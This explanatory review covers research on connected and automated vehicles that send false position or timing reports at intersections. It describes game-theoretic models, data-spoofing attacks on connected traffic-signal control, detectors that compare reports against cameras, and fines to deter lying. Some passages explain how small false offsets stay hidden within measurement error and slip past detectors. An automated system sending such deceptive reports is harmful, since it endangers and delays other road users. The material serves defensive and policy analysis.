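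A then loses three seconds on average whether it yields or drives on. How often it drives on depends on what B risks. Suppose a late vehicle loses three seconds if it is honest. If it lies, it loses nothing when A yields and five seconds when A drives on. A then has to drive on 60% of the time, because only then does a late vehicle lose the same amount on average by lying as by being honest. Honest early vehicles also suffer, since A ignores 60% of their claims.

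With the crash penalty of 1,000 seconds, this balance disappears. Every late vehicle lies, and A always yields because a one in five chance of a crash is far too high.

### A false offset of 20 centimetres

*Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies two vehicles that decide whether to pass or yield at an unsignalised intersection. Both travel at 40 km/h, and the vehicle closer to the intersection should go first. If it is one metre closer, it would lose about 1.4 seconds by waiting, while the other vehicle loses about 1.3.

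The leader cannot measure the other vehicle's position exactly, so there is some probability $p$ that the other is really ahead and has already decided to pass. Passing first is the only equilibrium for the leader if

$$p < \frac{L + l + g}{vR},$$

where $L$ is the width of the road (10 metres), $l$ the length of a vehicle (5 metres), $g$ the gap between the two, $v$ their speed and $R$ the penalty for a collision (10,000 seconds). With a one-metre gap, the limit is about one in 7,000. Above it, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader yields, and Li, Huang and colleagues expect this cautious one to prevail.

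When two vehicles share independent position measurements, each with a standard deviation of ten centimetres, averaging them halves the variance. However, the vehicle behind can add 20 centimetres to the position it sends, which makes it appear ten centimetres farther forward in the average. An offset this small is hard to distinguish from ordinary measurement error. The vehicle behind could also claim that it has already decided to pass, but this lie is easier to recognise.

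If the leader knows its own position exactly, these numbers imply that it may yield at gaps of up to about 36 centimetres when it relies on its own sensors. Honest sharing reduces that limit to about 26 centimetres, and the false offset raises it back to about 36. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that deception leaves the vehicles worse off than no communication. By this calculation, a false offset of 20 centimetres only cancels the benefit of communicating, but a larger one would leave the vehicles worse off.

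The simulations covered gaps from 0 to 20 metres, with 30 random trials for each uncertain case. Deception made the leader yield over a wider range of gaps than honest sharing did. It also made collisions more likely at gaps of about 15 metres, where the second vehicle has barely enough room to pass without slowing down. The study presents these results as graphs, without percentages for delay or collisions, and 30 trials are too few to estimate a small collision risk.

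If vehicles lie whenever they can gain from it, other vehicles will learn to ignore their messages. But some messages give the sender no incentive to lie. For example, a vehicle that announces it will yield has no reason to drive on afterwards, because the other vehicle will then be in its way. *To Signal or Not to Signal?* (2025) found that, in another game between road users, optional communication benefited the sender and improved safety for everyone more than compulsory communication did.

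### Rules that change with the level of deception

Two papers from the University of Huddersfield use Bayesian games to decide when a vehicle should yield. The university's public records give only their abstracts, which contain no figures for delay or collisions.

*Decision-Making under Deception at Intersections* (2026) models a leading and a lagging vehicle. Each incurs the sum of its penalties for lost time, discomfort and danger, which depend on the vehicles' positions and the probability of deception. Simulations compared fixed yielding rules, adaptive rules and rules based on a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium rules significantly reduced the harm from deception and were fairer.

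The second paper, *Strategic Coalition-Based Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles Under Deceptive Behaviour at Intersections* (2026), by Banaie Heravan, Babaei and colleagues, extends the approach to four vehicles. It has been accepted for a September 2026 conference in Naples. The researchers treat false reports as the choice of a rational vehicle, not as an attack or a sensor fault. They found that the best decision switches abruptly as deception increases, much as A's does at 70% in the example above. A fixed rule cannot adjust to this switch. If A always yields, it wastes time once most claims are false, and if it never yields, it makes the wrong choice whenever a claim is true.

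Banaie Heravan and colleagues also grouped vehicles by direction and conflicts, and let the groups make decisions. This substantially reduced unsafe simultaneous moves compared with vehicles deciding independently. A simple calculation shows one possible reason. Suppose four vehicles approach, one from each direction, all going straight on, and each drives on with probability one half. The chance that at least one from each road drives on is $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac34$, or 56%. If the two vehicles on each road decide together, it falls to 25%.

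Both papers describe how a vehicle should act when the information it receives may be false. The vehicle would need to know how often other vehicles send false information, but neither abstract describes a way to measure this.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are the main protection for vehicle messages in North America. A vehicle signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver uses a certificate to check that the message came from an enrolled device and that nobody has altered it. This stops an outsider from sending messages in B's name, but the signature is still valid if B itself reports 9.9 when the true value is 10.5. Medam (2026) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that a vehicle with valid credentials can keep sending plausible false data indefinitely.

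A signature is still useful for enforcement, because B cannot later deny having sent the time. But to protect privacy, vehicles use short-lived certificates that don't reveal a lasting identity. To count a vehicle's false reports over several months, an authority would need a way to link its certificates.

### False data in connected traffic signals

The best-known measurements of the harm that signed false data can do come from intersections with traffic lights. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets green times using the positions and speeds vehicles broadcast. I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real intersections in Arizona and California.

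In simulation, false data from a single vehicle increased total delay by up to 68.1%. I-SIG cuts delay by 26.6% when it isn't attacked, so an increase that large leaves delay 23.4% higher than it would be without the system. In a simulation based on traffic counts from a real intersection, an attack blocked an entire approach, and 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

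One vehicle had so much influence because the roadside computers were too slow for the full planning method, and the simplified version gave too much weight to a single late arrival. Faster computers would not solve the problem while many vehicles still lack radios, since the system must use the data it receives to infer where those vehicles are. Chen and colleagues recommended more robust planning methods for this transition period, more powerful roadside computers, and checks against roadside sensors.

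Huang, Chen and colleagues later showed in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2021) that an attacker would not need to know the system's program. In their simulations of I-SIG, one form of attack raised total delay by 19% and another raised it by 23%.

### Checking reports against sensors

Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, built a detector of the kind that the 2018 study recommended. It compares the position a vehicle reports with what a roadside camera records. The camera covers only about 90 metres, but messages can come from 300 metres away, so for more distant vehicles the detector uses a model of how drivers follow one another. In this model, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping gap of eight metres, should be about 30 metres behind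 the one in front.

The detector then takes the five vehicles whose reports differ most from the estimates and recalculates the signal plan, leaving out one of them at a time. If leaving a vehicle out reduces the predicted total delay by enough, the detector flags it. The table shows the share of attacks it detected in simulation at three false-alarm rates. The first row covers a different form of attack from the other three.

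| Share of vehicles with radios | 7% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 99.1% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 85.6% | 69.6% |

Camera errors hardly affected these results because they were much smaller than the false reports' errors. An attacker usually had to report a position more than 18 metres from the expected one to cause much delay, while the simulated camera error had a standard deviation of 1.7 metres.

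The detector would be much less useful against a vehicle that sends false reports only to cross sooner. The 20-centimetre offset in the study by Li, Huang and colleagues is far smaller than the camera error. The second step could also miss selfish lies, because it checks for reports that increase everyone's delay, and false reports in the two-vehicle reporting game sometimes lowered the total cost.

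A simpler check uses a camera at the stop line to compare the time a vehicle reported with the time it entered. This would expose B if it claimed 9.9 and arrived at 10.5. An authority could also use it to enforce the rule that vehicles must cross exactly at their assigned times. But it cannot expose a vehicle that speeds up to meet a falsely early time, or a second-place vehicle whose reported time the manager has replaced with a later one.

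### How large a fine has to be

For lies that sensors can detect, the authority can set a fine. Let $G$ be what a lie is worth to the vehicle's owner, $\pi$ the probability of detection and $F$ the fine. A liar gains $G - \pi F$ on average, so lying does not pay if

$$\pi F > G.$$

Suppose a lie is worth ten cents. The authority checks one crossing in 200, and its sensors detect 80% of the lies at the crossings it checks. The probability of detection is then $0.8/200 = 0.004$, so the fine must exceed 25 euros, close to the 30 euros in the earlier spot-check example. If the authority checked every crossing, a fine just above 12.5 cents would be enough. The authority can also reduce the gain from lying, $G$, for example with a speed limit that prevents B from getting there first.

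This calculation assumes that the authority never fines an honest vehicle. If it wrongly fines an honest vehicle with probability $\alpha$, honesty costs $\alpha F$ on average, and the condition becomes

$$(\pi - \alpha)F > G.$$

Honest vehicles will sometimes miss their reported times because a pedestrian steps out or the car ahead brakes. Suppose their arrival errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one second. A dishonest vehicle reports a time one second earlier than it expects to arrive, which again gains it ten cents. A camera checks every crossing, and the authority fines any vehicle that is late by more than a set tolerance.

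| Tolerance | Honest vehicles fined | Liars fined | Smallest fine that deters | Average cost to an honest vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15.9% | 50% | 29 cents | 4.6 cents |
| 2 seconds | 2.3% | 15.9% | 74 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 3 seconds | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.67 euros | 0.6 cents |

With a wider tolerance, most honest vehicles avoid the fine, but the few that are fined pay more. If the law capped the fine at one euro, the three-second tolerance would no longer deter the lie. Honest owners could also avoid the fine by reporting later times than they expect, so the fine would replace falsely early reports with falsely late ones.

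Research on detecting false messages has found the same trade-off. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) simulated an intersection with a blocked view, where four observers measured the same vehicle's position. With a tolerance below 0.15 on the paper's scale, the mechanism too often treated harmless deviations as threats, and above 0.2 it became insensitive to false reports. *IPEK* (2026), a scheme for rating how much vehicles can trust one another, allows for honest mistakes by assuming that vehicles farther from an event are more likely to misjudge it.

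Repeated checks make it easier to tell a lie from a random error. If a manufacturer's cars report times that are 0.3 seconds too early, a single crossing will not reveal it when honest errors have a standard deviation of one second. Over 100 crossings, the standard error of the average falls to 0.1 seconds, so a 0.3-second bias stands out. However, a badly calibrated sensor could produce the same bias. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), an industry paper, notes that false data may be accidental and calls for proportionate responses, such as a software update or restrictions on a vehicle's certificates.

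ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) is a European technical standard that specifies how to report suspicious messages. Vehicles and roadside units send their observations to a central authority, which analyses them together. Its findings can lead to the suspected sender's certificates being revoked. This penalty is severe because other vehicles would then reject all of the sender's messages, including its safety warnings.

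Medam warns that a filter strict enough to stop every false alert may also discard a genuine emergency-braking message. In Medam's proposed design, each vehicle passes uncertain cases to a roadside unit, which compares observations from several vehicles. The design allows up to 60 milliseconds for both steps. It has not yet been tested in simulations or on the road.

### Selfish and malicious senders

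A selfish sender lies to save time or money, so a large enough expected fine will stop it. It also has good reason to avoid a collision or a traffic jam that would delay it too. A malicious sender may want the jam itself. For that sender, $G$ might be worth thousands of euros, more than any reasonable fine. The fine might also fall on the wrong person, since Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker could take over somebody else's vehicle. Charging vehicles for the delay they cause has the same weakness, because it deters only senders who would rather keep the money than cause the delay.

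The defence against malicious senders is to limit the effect of any one message. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) covers both attackers and vehicles that refuse to cooperate. It uses a measure of trust in each vehicle to keep the others safe, and reschedules crossings so that a single vehicle cannot hold up the rest. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (Li, Hua and Sun, 2024), a vehicle infers another vehicle's motives from its behaviour and gives more weight to safety as a possible collision gets closer.

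After detecting corrupted data, the operator of a signal system still has to keep traffic moving without relying on those data. *MDRC* (2026) presents a method for recovering a usable picture of the traffic when sensor data are corrupted or missing. It tests the method on real roadside sensor recordings with parts hidden, and in a laboratory set-up with a commercial signal controller whose built-in safety limits stayed in force.
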